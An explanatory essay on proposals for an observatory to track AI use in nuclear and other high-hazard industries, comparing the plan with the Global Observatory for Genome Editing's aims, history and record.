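# Observatories for Tracking AI in Nuclear and Other High-Hazard Sectors, on the Model of the Global Observatory for Genome Editing

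## What a technology observatory is and why hazardous industries might need one

A technology observatory is a standing body that collects, analyses and publishes information about how people adopt a technology and the effects of its use. It cannot license the technology or punish its misuse. Many observatories work in public health. France founded the first of these in 1974 to inform regional policy, and *Conceptual Framework and Designing for a Seafarers' Health Observatory (SHO)* reported more than sixty worldwide. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (Verma and Williams, 2025) proposed such a body for artificial intelligence (AI) in nuclear energy, inspired by an observatory for gene editing.

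Proponents of an observatory argue that AI tools are entering nuclear research, design and operation quickly, with little record of where or why. Much of nuclear regulation grew out of the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, but if the industry waits for an accident to learn what its AI tools are doing, it will learn too late to prevent the harm.

### How an observatory differs from similar bodies

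Regulators, statistics offices, incident databases and advisory committees also gather information. They differ in what they collect, from whom, under what authority, and who has to act on the result.

European drugs policy offers an unusually clear legal model for an observatory. *Regulation (EC) No 1920/2006* (2006) barred the EU's drugs monitoring centre in Lisbon from taking any measure "beyond the sphere of information and the processing thereof", except to pass know-how to certain countries outside the Union. The centre gathered data on drug use and its consequences, largely through a national office in each member state. Governments had to keep those offices running and supply figures for five epidemiological indicators, though they could withhold whatever their own law classed as confidential. The centre could recommend common indicators but not impose them. When it spotted a new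 trend, it told the national authorities, who decided how to respond.

A nuclear regulator, by contrast, can require plants to give it information. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Licensee event report system* requires the holder of a licence to run an American nuclear power plant to report certain events to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) within 60 days of discovering them. These include shutdowns required by the plant's technical specifications and faults that could have stopped the plant from removing heat. The report must identify each failed component by manufacturer and model, and the NRC can demand more information. But a plant that handed half its maintenance planning to an AI system would not have to file a report under this rule as long as no listed event occurred.

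The table gives the usual pattern for each kind of body. Individual bodies depart from it.

| Body | What it collects | From whom | Under what power | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observatory | Patterns of use, reasons for use, early signs of trouble | Users, researchers, governments, existing records | Mostly consent; sometimes a law obliging governments to supply data | Nobody |
| Regulator | Proof of compliance, reports of listed events | Licence holders | Law, with penalties and the licence behind it | The licence holder, and the regulator itself |
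| Statistics office | Comparable figures for a whole population | Firms and households | Statistics law, which often compels a reply | Nobody |
| Incident database | Accounts of particular failures | People involved, or the press | Usually voluntary, compulsory in some industries | Nobody, unless an operator or regulator runs it |
| Advisory committee | Expert opinion on set questions | Its members and witnesses | Its charter or appointment | The body that asked, which often need only consider the advice |

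An observatory resembles a statistics office, but its subject often lacks agreed definitions, so it has to work out what is worth counting and then explain what the counts mean. *Measuring health inequities in low and middle income countries* (Guerra, Borde and Salgado de Snyder, 2016) gives a health observatory four tasks: gathering data, processing them into indicators, interpreting the results in their local context, and disseminating them to audiences from ministries to the general public. Interpretation is easily lost. In its study of Brazil's observatory on health inequities, the paper reports a concern, described by the host centre's coordinator in 2015, that the observatory was functioning as a database and not producing the evidence that policymakers needed.

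The column on power matters more than it may seem. In 2016 the European Commission chose to build an observatory for nanomaterials, substances engineered at the scale of billionths of a metre, instead of a compulsory EU register of products, judging this the most cost-effective option. *The European Union Observatory for Nanomaterials* (2018), from the Dutch public health institute RIVM, examined the result. The observatory generated no data of its own and compiled what others already held. One important source was the EU's chemicals registration system, which at the time did not require companies to state whether a substance was in nano form and did not cover quantities below one tonne a year. The compulsory French and Belgian registers started at 100 grams, one ten-thousandth of that amount. RIVM concluded that the observatory would not cover the whole market in enough detail to be useful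 to consumers.

An observatory that only compiles existing information will have the same gaps as its sources. This problem is worse for AI in nuclear work, where Verma and Williams describe the uses as poorly documented. A nuclear observatory would have to collect its own data, and without a law requiring people to answer, it would depend on voluntary answers. The nanomaterials case also gives some reason for worry, because several voluntary reporting schemes had already failed there, with low response rates and an unreliable picture of actual use.

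### Embedding

A technology is embedded once it is part of an organisation's routine work and people and procedures have come to depend on it. This tends to happen without anyone deciding that it should.

Suppose a power plant buys an AI assistant to search its archive of manuals and repair records. At first, engineers ask it for a pump's procedure and check the answer against the original document. Later, they ask it to summarize the pump's repair history, and fewer of them open the originals. The maintenance planner starts using the summaries to judge which pumps can wait until the next shutdown. After two years, the archivist has retired, nobody has replaced her, and the newer staff have never planned a shutdown any other way. The tool now influences which safety equipment gets attention, but a register of software purchases would still list it as document search.

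The example is invented, but it starts from ordinary practice. Verma and Williams mention ChatOPG, an assistant that the Canadian utility Ontario Power Generation developed with Microsoft, and a wider, mostly undocumented use of generative AI by nuclear engineers and students to analyse data and write reports. They worry about staff losing skills and about how far professionals still verify a model's output, but they measure neither. Their paper lists applications, from reactor core design to maintenance planning, without counting them, so "rapid" embedding is so far an informed impression. The lack of data weakens the case for alarm somewhat, but it is also a fair argument for having someone collect it.

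### What makes a sector high-hazard

High-hazard sectors, such as nuclear power, aviation, chemicals, and offshore oil and gas, are industries in which accidents are rare but can harm many people. Because accidents are so rare, people cannot learn much by counting them.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that each reactor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident in any year. The world's 400 or so reactors would then have one about every 25 years. If a new practice doubled the risk at all of them, the average wait would drop to twelve and a half years, but the chance of a decade without an accident would still be about 45 percent, compared with 67 percent at the old rate. An inspector could therefore learn very little about whether the practice was dangerous from ten years without an accident, and even less if only a few dozen plants had adopted it.

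The other difficulty is that a decision can contribute to an accident decades after it is made. In March 2011 a tsunami overtopped the seawall at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and flooded most of the emergency diesel generators, which were supposed to power the cooling systems when the grid failed. Three reactors melted down. Verma and Williams stress that the height of the seawall and the placement of the generators were decided before construction began, roughly four decades earlier, and that both made the accident worse. They borrow the term "slow disasters" for accidents that grow out of poor or deferred decisions, and they argue that choices about AI in today's reactor designs could likewise contribute to a future accident.

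A record of design choices can preserve the assumptions behind them, so that someone can reopen a choice when knowledge changes. For the seawall at Fukushima, the assumption was the largest wave the designers expected. For an AI tool, it might be the range of conditions in its training data, or the expectation that an engineer will check every output. The seawall is easy to pick out of Fukushima's thousands of design choices in hindsight, but a record of them all would not have shown an observer in the 1960s which ones would prove fatal.

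### Safety, security and safeguards

The nuclear industry sorts its concerns under three headings, often shortened to 3S. Safety means preventing accidents, limiting their consequences, and protecting workers, the public and the environment from unintended releases of radiation. Security means preventing theft, sabotage and other deliberate harm. Safeguards prevent the diversion of nuclear material to weapons, chiefly through careful accounting.

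Verma and Williams note that the three can conflict, and the archive assistant is an example. To help an engineer trace a fault, it needs the drawings, equipment status and repair history in one searchable place. This improves safety, but it also lets a thief with one stolen password ask in plain language which components protect the reactor and which are out of service. Without the assistant, he would have to find the documents and understand them himself.

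Separate authorities often oversee the three fields, so one authority may record the benefit while another records the drawback. An observatory that tracked only safety would count the assistant as an improvement.

### Anticipatory governance and its five parts

If accidents are too rare and come too late to learn from, somebody has to act on weaker evidence. Anticipatory governance means steering a technology this way, by detecting early signs and acting on them while the technology's effects are still uncertain. Guston's *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014) defines it as a broad capacity, extended through society, to act on many kinds of input and manage emerging technologies "while such management is still possible".

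Verma and Williams divide anticipatory governance into five parts: hindsight, insight, topsight, prescience and engagement. The first four come from *Foresight and anticipatory governance* (2009), in which Leon Fuerth, formerly national security adviser to US Vice President Al Gore, treated them as the ingredients of foresight. Engagement comes from Guston's work on nanotechnology, which groups it with foresight and "integration", meaning close collaboration between social scientists and laboratory researchers. An observatory's data would help far more with some of these parts than with others.

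Hindsight is awareness of forces that began in the past and persist in changed form. For a nuclear observatory, this mostly means knowing how earlier technologies entered the industry and how regulators handled them. Accident inquiries and archives already contain much of this history, so new data add little at first but more as the observatory's own records age.

The meaning of "insight" has shifted. Fuerth uses it for a government's awareness of its own purposes and biases, and his examples of its absence are the American interventions in Vietnam and Iraq. Verma and Williams keep this sense in their definition, but when they discuss the nuclear sector they use the word for knowledge of how organisations use AI and why. Insight in this second sense depends on an observatory more than any other part does, because the information hardly exists elsewhere. The older sense is still worth keeping,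 because the people who run an observatory have funders and expectations of their own, which a survey of the industry will not reveal.

Topsight is a view of how the parts of a system work together. A reactor depends on the power grid and may soon supply industrial customers directly. AI could add connections that staff at any single plant can't see. If forty plants rely on one supplier's model, staff at each plant know only about their own contract. Only someone who collects information from all forty would notice that one faulty update could reach them all.

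Prescience is sensitivity to weak signals of what may become possible. Fuerth calls it mysterious and doubts that anyone can instil it in people who lack it. His examples are novelists such as Jules Verne and H.G. Wells. Verma and Williams make it more practical by looking for weak signals in current research and asking where industry might apply that research. An observatory can track papers and pilot projects for this purpose, but people still have to judge which ones matter.

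Engagement is a two-way exchange between experts and the public about values and goals. *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (Guston, 2010) describes a citizens' forum on nanotechnology and human enhancement that Guston's centre held in 2008 at six places across the United States. Usage data can give such a forum facts to discuss, although they cannot show what people want.

The most direct call for data in Fuerth's paper falls outside all five parts. He complains that American policymakers usually discover that a policy has failed only when the failure is obvious and expensive. He proposes that every policy come with information streams to monitor, indicators fixed in advance, and periodic audits by teams that report independently. An observatory could do much of this work, but it could not supply two other things Fuerth considers essential: a way for foresight to reach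 decisions, and officials open-minded enough to use it. He saw little sign that the US National Intelligence Council's long-range forecasts had influenced officials' thinking, though some drew on hundreds of scholars over several years.

### Can anyone anticipate usefully?

The main objection to all this is that foresight has a weak record of prediction. Fuerth himself, writing in the middle of the financial crisis, said that advocates of anticipatory governance should regard their ideas as deeply challenged, and asked what foresight had to offer beyond the advice to expect surprises. *Wasted futures*, from the OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation, points out that plenty of publications foresaw a financial crisis before 2008 and an animal-borne pandemic before 2019, but concedes that many more describe events that never happen. The successful forecasts are therefore weak evidence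 that foresight can predict events, because the misses are more numerous and have not been counted.

Defenders reply that prediction was never the aim. Guston traces "anticipation" to Latin words for taking possession beforehand and uses it to mean a capacity to respond. In his view, people should deliberate over several plausible futures instead of relying on one. The reply is sound as far as it goes, but it makes failure harder to detect because, unlike a forecast, a claim to be better prepared almost never turns out to be wrong. The fair test is whether anyone did something differently. Guston offers one such case, in which researchers changed the focus of their work after a scenario workshop on a device for diagnosing disease before symptoms appear. The effect was real but small, and the report of it comes from the centre that ran the workshop.

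The philosopher Alfred Nordmann accepts preparedness as the goal but denies that imagining the future is the way to reach it. In *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, he observes that firefighters train for an aircraft hitting a nuclear plant without picturing a transformed society, because such accidents can already happen. He also argues that focusing too much on possible futures can obscure the present. His example is fracking, an old idea that took policymakers and technology assessors by surprise because they expected the energy mix to depend on the latest scientific advances. Urueña (2022) responds that Nordmann overlooks how varied anticipatory practices are, and supports this by distinguishing four modes of anticipation.

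The dispute mainly affects where an observatory should spend its money. Nordmann's argument counts against elaborate scenarios of the nuclear plant of 2050, but not against recording how plants are using AI tools this year. He himself recommends monitoring the consequences of decisions as they unfold. A careful record of present use is valuable on either view, which is a good reason to build it first.

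Europe's drug monitoring centre dates from 1993. Thirty years later, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1322* (2023) replaced it with an agency that must also issue alerts and carry out regular foresight exercises, using the information available to it. When a new drug causes concern, national offices have two weeks to answer the agency's questions, and the agency must report to the European Commission and the member states within five weeks of making its requests to other EU agencies. This process can work even if nobody predicted the drug, but only if the national offices already exist.

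## The Global Observatory for Genome Editing: what was proposed and what it became

The Global Observatory for Genome Editing, which inspired Verma and Williams, has little in common with Europe's drugs agency. No law obliges anyone to send it data. According to its profile at the Paris Peace Forum, it is a grant-funded project. Its directors are Sheila Jasanoff of Harvard, who studies how democracies govern science, Benjamin Hurlbut of Arizona State University, and Krishanu Saha, a biomedical engineer at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Anyone who wants to copy the observatory needs to know how much of the directors' original plan was carried out.

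Writers often call the observatory the "Global Observatory on Gene Editing", and even people close to it vary the name. The Templeton Foundation, its main early funder, titles the project "Global Observatory for Gene Editing", and ASU News' *ASU to co-host international summit on genome editing* (2025) quotes Hurlbut calling it the observatory "on Genome Editing".

### The call for a "broad societal consensus"

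Genome editing means changing an organism's DNA at chosen places, most often with CRISPR–Cas9, a tool in which a strand of RNA guides a cutting enzyme to its target. When doctors edit the blood cells of a patient with sickle cell disease, only that patient's body changes. Editing an embryo, egg or sperm cell is called heritable or germline editing because the resulting child can pass the change on to later generations.

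In December 2015 the US National Academies, Britain's Royal Society and the Chinese Academy of Sciences held an international summit on human gene editing. The organising committee concluded that it would be irresponsible to use germline editing in the clinic until researchers had shown it to be safe and effective, regulators could oversee it, and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. It also called for an international forum with a wide range of perspectives.

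Almost anyone could accept that phrase, partly because it left open who had to agree and about what. Hurlbut, Jasanoff and colleagues (2018) analysed it word by word in *Building Capacity for a Global Genome Editing Observatory*. The paper's 27 authors included biologists, lawyers and philosophers. The observatory initiative had grown out of a meeting at Harvard in April 2017.

They wanted "broad" to cover different ways of thinking as well as different nations. German debate starts from a constitutional commitment to human dignity. Canadian law on assisted reproduction protects the integrity of the human genome. In the United States, the main legal control is the Food and Drug Administration's authority over clinical use, which by law covers only safety and efficacy. A panel that opens by asking whether an embryo edit is safe has therefore adopted the American starting point. A German member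 who thinks the edit would violate human dignity even if it were harmless can raise that objection only later, if the agenda allows it.

The word "societal" mattered because an edit is an act of design. At present nobody plans another person's genes, so everyone starts life on equal terms in that respect. Hurlbut and colleagues argued that even a small edit could change the relationship between parents and children, however healthy the child. On "consensus", they thought people should first agree on what was at stake and which risks deserved immediate concern, and could agree later on whether to allow a particular use.

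### Why the founders thought the debate too narrow

Jasanoff and Hurlbut (2018) proposed the observatory in *A Global Observatory for Gene Editing*, published in *Nature* in March 2018. They began with an August 2017 report that scientists had corrected a mutation in viable human embryos, and warned that well-intentioned research could lead humanity into a future it had not agreed to.

Their central argument, in passages that National Review reprinted, is that bioethics committees tend to begin with risk and benefit because researchers at the frontier find those questions the most straightforward. If physical safety is the only issue, a laboratory can settle it by measuring, for example, how often the enzyme cuts DNA in the wrong place. Once the measurements look good, the committee seems to have finished its work, even though it has not discussed how to value human life, who should have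 taken part, or which concerns the participants left out.

Jasanoff later gave an example of how ordinary language narrows debate. In *Ethics First*, an essay on the observatory's launch, she examined the press release for the 2020 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, which honoured two pioneers of CRISPR. The release described a tool for "rewriting the code of life", a task that now took only a few weeks. In her view, such language makes heritable editing seem inevitable, so people discuss only what rules would make it safe, and not whether anyone should do it at all.

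The argument is persuasive about agendas, but it understates what safety objections achieve. They have been among the main reasons for holding back heritable editing, and people with very different moral views can share them. But better technology can remove them. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) describes a New York company, Origin Genomics, that is testing methods for repairing disease-causing genes in embryos and hopes to show that the benefits outweigh the risks. If it succeeds, the main questions left will be the ones Jasanoff and Hurlbut wanted to ask first.

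### What the observatory was supposed to do

A companion paper of the same title, by Saha, Hurlbut and colleagues (2018), set out the design. The observatory would have three functions:

- gather the ethical and policy responses to genome editing from around the world and make them visible;
- analyse how ideas were developing, where they conflicted and where people agreed;
- convene regular discussions, especially on neglected questions and with people whom others seldom hear.

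The gathering function was needed because, as Saha and colleagues pointed out, nobody had produced a comprehensive account of how countries were responding to genome editing, although many expert bodies had offered advice on behalf of all humanity. They also complained that public consultations were usually single events with a narrow purpose. A standing body could return to the same questions year after year and notice when the answers changed.

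The paper is also definite that the observatory would not supply policy advice, define universal principles or forge a consensus. The founders hoped that better discussion would improve the advice and policies that other people produced. They accepted that a consensus might take the form of a temporary agreement to slow or stop some research until wider debate had taken place, but the observatory would not itself demand such an agreement.

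This restraint rests on what the founders call a "cosmopolitan ethic". At a minimum, it requires everyone in a discussion to accept that there may be more than one valid way to analyse what is at stake. Hurlbut and colleagues consider scientists' views essential but do not rank them above religion, philosophy, law or culture. A geneticist and a theologian who disagree about embryos would each have to treat the other's starting point as a serious position rather than an error to correct before the real discussion begins.

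This rule covers how to hold a conversation, but not what a government should do when the conversation ends in disagreement. The paper lists that problem among the matters still in dispute.

None of the three functions involves collecting data on experiments, laboratories or patients. The founders proposed to observe the debate about genome editing and leave the tracking of its use mostly to others.

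### From He Jiankui to the launch

Others were also trying to widen the discussion. Two days after the Nature article, European researchers meeting in Paris launched ARRIGE, an association for responsible genome editing (Smalley, 2018, *As CRISPR–Cas adoption soars, summit calls for genome editing oversight*).

Eight months later, in November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui told the second international summit, in Hong Kong, that twin girls had been born, the first children with edited genomes. The 2015 conditions had not prevented him from using CRISPR on embryos to alter a gene called CCR5, which he hoped would make the children resistant to HIV. Chemistry World's *Human genome editing in perspective* notes that the work lacked proper authorisation. He Jiankui served three years in prison. According to Foong's *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2025), he has since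 resumed gene editing research without support from the Chinese government.

During the summit, the Center for Genetics and Society, an American advocacy group, published a civil society statement saying that he had violated the condition of broad societal consensus. The statement urged the organisers to condemn him and to call on governments and the United Nations for enforceable moratoria. But the organisers' closing statement, which the group quotes in *Dispatch from the Gene Editing Summit*, said it was time to define a "translational pathway" (a route from the laboratory to the patient) towards clinical trials of heritable editing. This strongly supported the founders' complaint about agendas, since the organisers were planning the route before anyone had established a consensus on whether to take it.

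The births are weaker evidence for the observatory itself. Nobody could enforce the 2015 conditions, and the public learned of the experiment only after the twins were born. A forum on the meaning of human life would not have solved either problem. It might have affected what researchers considered acceptable, but that is hard to test.

*Editor's Journal* in Issues in Science and Technology reported that the Hong Kong committee also called for an ongoing international forum with a clearinghouse for information from many sources. So by the end of 2018 the scientific establishment and its critics both wanted a standing body, but they disagreed about who should set it up.

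Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha (2019), in *Democratic Governance of Human Germline Genome Editing*, opposed leaving the matter to an international commission convened by science academies. They argued that countries regulate biology in very different ways, and that a single commission would choose the questions for all of them with no claim to represent them. They called instead for scientists to reflect continually on their own practices with scholars from other fields and representatives of the public. The objection has force, but it also applies to their own project, because they were not elected either. They would have to argue that a body that issues no recommendations needs less of a mandate.

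They planned to open the observatory with a meeting in Berlin in the spring of 2020. The pandemic forced them to postpone it, and in the meantime the John Templeton Foundation agreed to fund the project for several years. The observatory launched online on 10 and 11 September 2020, with support from the Robert Bosch Academy, where Jasanoff had been a fellow.

The programme, Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society's *Genome Editing and Human Dignity*, put detailed questions to experts from different countries. The questions covered how the law in their jurisdiction defines and protects the human, whether regulators have authority over anything besides safety and efficacy, and which groups have had no say in public debate. Putting those questions to every country and publishing the answers in a common format would have fulfilled much of the first of the three functions.

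### The 2025 summit and the call for a charter

Science academies had led the first three international summits, the last of them in London in March 2023. The observatory organised the fourth, on 21–23 May 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Attendance was free, and people could also follow the summit online. The funders were the Templeton Foundation and the McQuillan Institute, which focuses on science, technology and the human future.

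On the last day the organising committee issued a statement calling for a Charter on Emerging Technologies and Human Dignity. The *Global Observatory for Genome Editing Summit Statement* gives four principles to guide the drafting:

1. Begin with questions of human dignity and the common good.
2. Reconsider current systems of innovation and how they distribute benefits and risks.
3. Expand the range of questions for deliberation.
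4. Reimagine the limits of research.

That August, in *A Reset for Bioethics*, Jasanoff, Hurlbut and colleagues (2025) developed the same four ideas into a call for a new social compact to hold science and technology accountable for how they shape the meaning of human life.

In 2018 the founders said that the observatory would not define universal principles, but seven years later its summit committee wanted a charter that would set some out. The committee left the drafting to a future global process, and most of its four principles concern what people should discuss, which fits the original aim. The instruction to begin with dignity fits less well, because it puts one approach ahead of others. Hurlbut and colleagues had presented dignity as one approach among several, and as the starting point of German constitutional law and of a European convention on human rights and biomedicine.

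### How well it performed its functions

The gathering function has the weakest record. *Introducing Perspectives from the Global Observatory*, a May 2025 summary of the project by Moses, Hurlbut and colleagues, describes conversations over several years, across countries, professions and international organisations, and a set of commissioned essays. It mentions no public collection of laws and policies. The founders would probably have mentioned one there, so the observatory may not have built one.

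The task was feasible. *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues, 2020), published in October 2020, a month after the launch, surveyed policy in 106 countries and found relevant documents, from statutes to ethical guidelines, in 96 of them. One of its four authors, the philosopher Françoise Baylis, had signed both of the 2018 papers and later sat on the summit's organising committee, so the observatory's own circle had the necessary skill. A single survey goes out of date, but a standing body could have kept it current.

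Staffing may help explain the gap. A University of Texas Medical Branch grant record, *Global Observatory for Genome Editing*, shows that Harvard paid $64,951 for 40 percent of the bioethicist Jacob Moses's time over ten months, or a third of a working year. He was to do research for the summit, take part in weekly planning meetings and up to five four-day working sessions, and contribute to joint publications. This is only one award, and others may have paid for different work, but part-time academics preparing a conference could hardly have followed legislation in a hundred countries as well.

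The analysis function did better, at least in volume. The CRISPR Journal published 18 invited essays to accompany the summit. By Moses and colleagues' account, the contributors came from engineering, medicine, theology, global health, activism and other fields, and reached different conclusions. Some remained firmly opposed to heritable editing, while others thought the ethical priority was to give more people access to genome editing. According to the introduction, many of them agreed on the need for more opportunities to deliberate. This is roughly the analysis of tensions and areas of agreement proposed in 2018. But the organisers chose the contributors, so the essays show how widely opinions can differ but not how common each opinion is.

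The observatory's main strength was bringing people together. The announced speakers included the geneticist George Church and the dean of Harvard Medical School, George Daley, and the president of the US National Academy of Sciences, Marcia McNutt, gave a keynote. They shared the programme with scholars of religion and disability, lawyers, artists, journalists and campaigners. Biopolitical Times' *Fourth International Summit on Genome Editing Emphasizes Ethical and Societal Concerns* reports that scientific presentations were in the minority and were spread across panels with people from other fields. Its publisher, the Center for Genetics and Society, took part in the summit and has long opposed heritable editing, so its account is sympathetic, but the earlier summits did concentrate on science and technique.

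The record on neglected voices is more mixed. Saha and colleagues had promised significant participation from the global South, but of the 27 people who signed the founding papers, only one worked outside North America and Europe, at an institution in South Korea. Nine of the 17 members of the 2025 organising committee came from that original group. The Center for Genetics and Society held a useful discussion at the summit about bringing excluded voices to the table, but only as a side event. Speakers, including Sarojini Nadimpally of the Indian women's health group Sama, discussed how hard it is for such groups to take part on their own terms and to get organisers to listen.

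Nobody has shown that a law or policy resulted from the observatory's work, and its founders do not claim one in their summaries. Since they had said they were not offering policy advice, a fairer test is whether other bodies began to ask different questions. One suggestive case is the academies' 2023 London summit, which dropped the talk of a pathway to trials. Its closing statement said that heritable editing "remains unacceptable at this time" and that public debate was important for resolving "whether" anyone should use it. Jasanoff had spoken there for the observatory, on a panel about civil society and public engagement, according to the National Academies programme. But more than four years had passed since the He Jiankui scandal, and many others had criticised the earlier wording, so there is no way to tell how much the observatory contributed to the change.

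### Critics and the founders' answers

The most direct criticism comes from Schutz (2025), who sympathises with the project and wants to preserve it. In *Cosmopolitan bioethics under pressure*, published in the December issue of The CRISPR Journal, he reflects on the summit and describes a tension between scientific urgency and ethical deliberation. He sees limits in what he calls the observatory's "anthropology-first" approach, which begins with the question of what a human being is. He also questions its habit of presenting genome editing as a "wicked problem", a term from planning theory for a problem with no agreed definition and no final solution, and argues that inequalities of knowledge and power between countries still shape global bioethics. He recommends engaging more honestly with competing moral convictions, practical needs and global inequality.

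The observatory took nearly five years from its launch to call for a charter, which illustrates the complaint about urgency. That same month, three organisations representing gene and cell therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable editing. Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) traces the moratorium proposal to a conference held only two months earlier. When news of commercial embryo editing followed that autumn, the three organisations reaffirmed their position in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025).

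The founders had already answered this kind of complaint. Saha and colleagues rejected the idea of a race towards fixed technological goals that leaves no time to discuss where people want to go. This is a good reply to a scientist who says that heritable editing is bound to happen, but it is less useful against a company that has investors and a laboratory and does not intend to wait. The two approaches could also complement each other, since a moratorium would give ten years for the debate the founders want, though somebody would still have to hold it.

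The proposal is harder to defend against the charge of vagueness. National Review's commentator welcomed it in 2018 but summed it up as "an international heart-to-heart" and called for enforceable checks and balances, which the observatory was never meant to provide. The founders regard their modesty as a virtue and argue that an agreement reached before people have settled the questions would be misleading. That is a reasonable defence of not issuing verdicts, but it does not explain why the design included no test of success, such as the number of countries covered or a list of expert bodies that had widened their agendas.

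John Dryzek and colleagues proposed a more specific way to widen the debate in their *Science* paper, *Global citizen deliberation on genome editing*. They wanted citizens from around the world to deliberate on the technology, partly because gaps in national regulation allow researchers to move unacceptable work to permissive countries. Outsiders could examine who took part in such an exercise and what it produced. The founders' objection to single events would also apply, unless someone repeated the exercise.

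A sceptic might also say that the observatory has drifted too far from science. The founders can point to the biologists among their authors and speakers, and to Saha, who runs a laboratory. Saha said at the summit that scientists now want reflection and dialogue as well as technical breakthroughs. This shows that scientists took part in the conversation, but not that the participants knew what clinics and laboratories were doing at the time.

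### Whether it ever counted experiments or clinics

The 2018 design did not include counting, and the founders' accounts of their work contain no totals for experiments, laboratories, clinics or patients. But in March 2019 an expert committee of the World Health Organization (WHO) called for a central registry of human genome editing research, according to the *Public health round-up* in the WHO's bulletin.

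In July and August 2026, news broke that two young children in China had died in gene-editing trials more than a year earlier. The trials were treating patients and did not involve heritable editing, but they were still genome editing. ELSI Friday Forum's *What Do China's Recent Gene Editing Deaths Mean for CRISPR Research* (2026), the notice for an online seminar on the ethics of genetics, asked whether the deaths were isolated or part of a trend, and what data were available to judge this. Two deaths would be one in ten if 20 children had been treated, but one in a thousand if 2,000 had. Nobody can tell which is closer to the truth without a count of the children treated, and discussion about human dignity cannot provide one.

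People without legal powers can still find out a good deal about how a technology is being used. In November 2026 Emma McDonald Kennedy described an investigation by the health news site STAT into "three-person IVF", a fertility technique that combines genetic material from three people. The United States prohibits it, but STAT's reporters found that clinics in countries without regulation now routinely offer it to foreign patients.

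## Deciding what the observatory is for

Verma and Williams modelled their nuclear observatory on a body that convenes debates, but they want it to start by surveying how people use AI and end by producing agreed norms. These jobs conflict. A plant engineer who answers a survey honestly may want to stay anonymous, but a regulator tracing a faulty tool needs to know which plants have it. A founder therefore has to settle the observatory's purpose before writing a questionnaire or hiring anyone.

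### The Verma and Williams plan

Verma and Williams set out the work roughly in this order:

1. An annual survey goes out internationally to researchers, practitioners, regulators and students, to document how they use AI. People whose applications are proprietary describe them in broad terms.
2. The organisers interview some of the respondents, and others whom they know through their professional networks in the United States and Australia.
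3. A website publishes the survey data and the analysis of the interviews, with introductory material on AI and nuclear energy for general readers.
4. Staff follow regulation and policy on AI in the nuclear sector and post developments on the site, along with news, analysis and opinion.
5. Periodic workshops bring AI experts, nuclear experts and members of the public together to discuss benefits, risks and harms.
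6. The last workshops try to produce consensus-based norms for adopting AI, and practical measures for anticipatory governance.

They would also explore a confidential review board for work that nobody can disclose. They want to observe small trials of anticipatory governance at several nuclear sites before anyone tries it on a larger scale. They give no budget, timetable or target number of responses.

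One of their demands goes beyond this plan. They write that declarations of AI use "must be required" in every aspect of nuclear work, as many journals already require of authors. The observatory would have to persuade employers, journals and regulators to impose that rule, or rely on voluntary declarations.

They also want the observatory to do more than survey. They distinguish three motives for anticipatory governance: reducing risk, letting a wider public help shape the future, and questioning the visions of the future that already drive a technology. They want a system that serves all three, but especially the last two, because they consider the current course of AI in the nuclear sector purely technocratic and almost certainly driven by a vision of plants that no longer need people for safety. A count of AI tools helps mainly with reducing risk. It might show that 30 plants have bought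 software to automate control rooms, but not whether the public wants plants without operators.

### Whether anyone has carried it out

A basic web search in December 2026, twenty months after the proposal, found the paper but no sign that the observatory exists, such as a website, survey results or workshop reports. This is only weak evidence that the project has stalled, since Verma and Williams may be working on it without publicity.

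Others have started on parts of the job. *Past, Present, and Future Applications of AI in the Nuclear Sector* (Dudenhoeffer, 2025), which the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation published in the same month as the proposal, drew on survey contributors. *AI in Nuclear Operations*, from the consultancy ScottMadden, tracks more than 60 AI deployments across American nuclear plants, in tasks such as searching documents and planning outages. About 60 percent were in active use with no measured operating benefit, although staff reported saving time. The list covers only power plants in one country, so it leaves out the researchers, students and regulators whom Verma and Williams want to reach.

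The workshops also have a partial counterpart. The American Nuclear Society's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* describes a project in which the Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, gathered expert views on AI in nuclear plants. One use they considered was AI that helps justify running a plant closer to its operating limits. The participants insisted on diverse and redundant barriers, and suggested checking the AI's output against physics models or fixed rules. These recommendations are already close to norms. A new observatory would add most by repeating its count every year in many countries and by involving the public.

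### What the genome editing model can supply

The table compares the nuclear plan with the genome editing observatory as its founders designed it in 2018.

| Function | Genome editing observatory | Nuclear AI plan | What transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering views and policies | Ethical and policy responses from around the world | Rules and policies on AI in nuclear work, and the views of experts and the public | The aim, but no working method |
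| Counting uses | None | Annual survey | Nothing |
| Analysis | Tensions and areas of agreement between moral views | Survey results, and interviews about how and why people use AI | Some of it, for the interviews |
| Convening | Regular discussions, with attention to neglected questions and people | Workshops with experts and the public | Most of it |
| Reaching agreement | Not an aim | Consensus-based norms | A warning about timing |
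| Handling secrets | No provision | Broad descriptions, perhaps a confidential review board | Nothing |

Verma and Williams say their website will serve as a "universal clearinghouse" for information on AI in the nuclear sector. The genome editing observatory is mostly a model for holding discussions, so they will need another model for collecting records of AI use.

The two projects differ most over consensus. The narrowing of debate that Saha and colleagues warned about could also happen in a nuclear workshop. If the organisers ask participants to agree on how often an engineer should check an AI system's maintenance plan, they may never ask whether the system should write the plan at all.

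But norms are easier to justify here than in heritable genome editing. Nearly everyone in the nuclear industry wants to avoid accidents, whereas people disagree deeply about whether anyone should edit an embryo. Engineers are also already using AI tools and need some guidance now. The genome editing founders' warning is a good reason to put the broad questions first on the agenda, but not to leave engineers without norms.

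### The WHO registry of genome editing trials

WHO counts genome editing work in a registry, separate from the observatory, that it set up after its expert committee called for one in 2019. According to WHO's *Human Genome Editing (HGE) Registry*, the committee considered failure to register relevant work "a fundamental violation of the principle of responsible stewardship of science".

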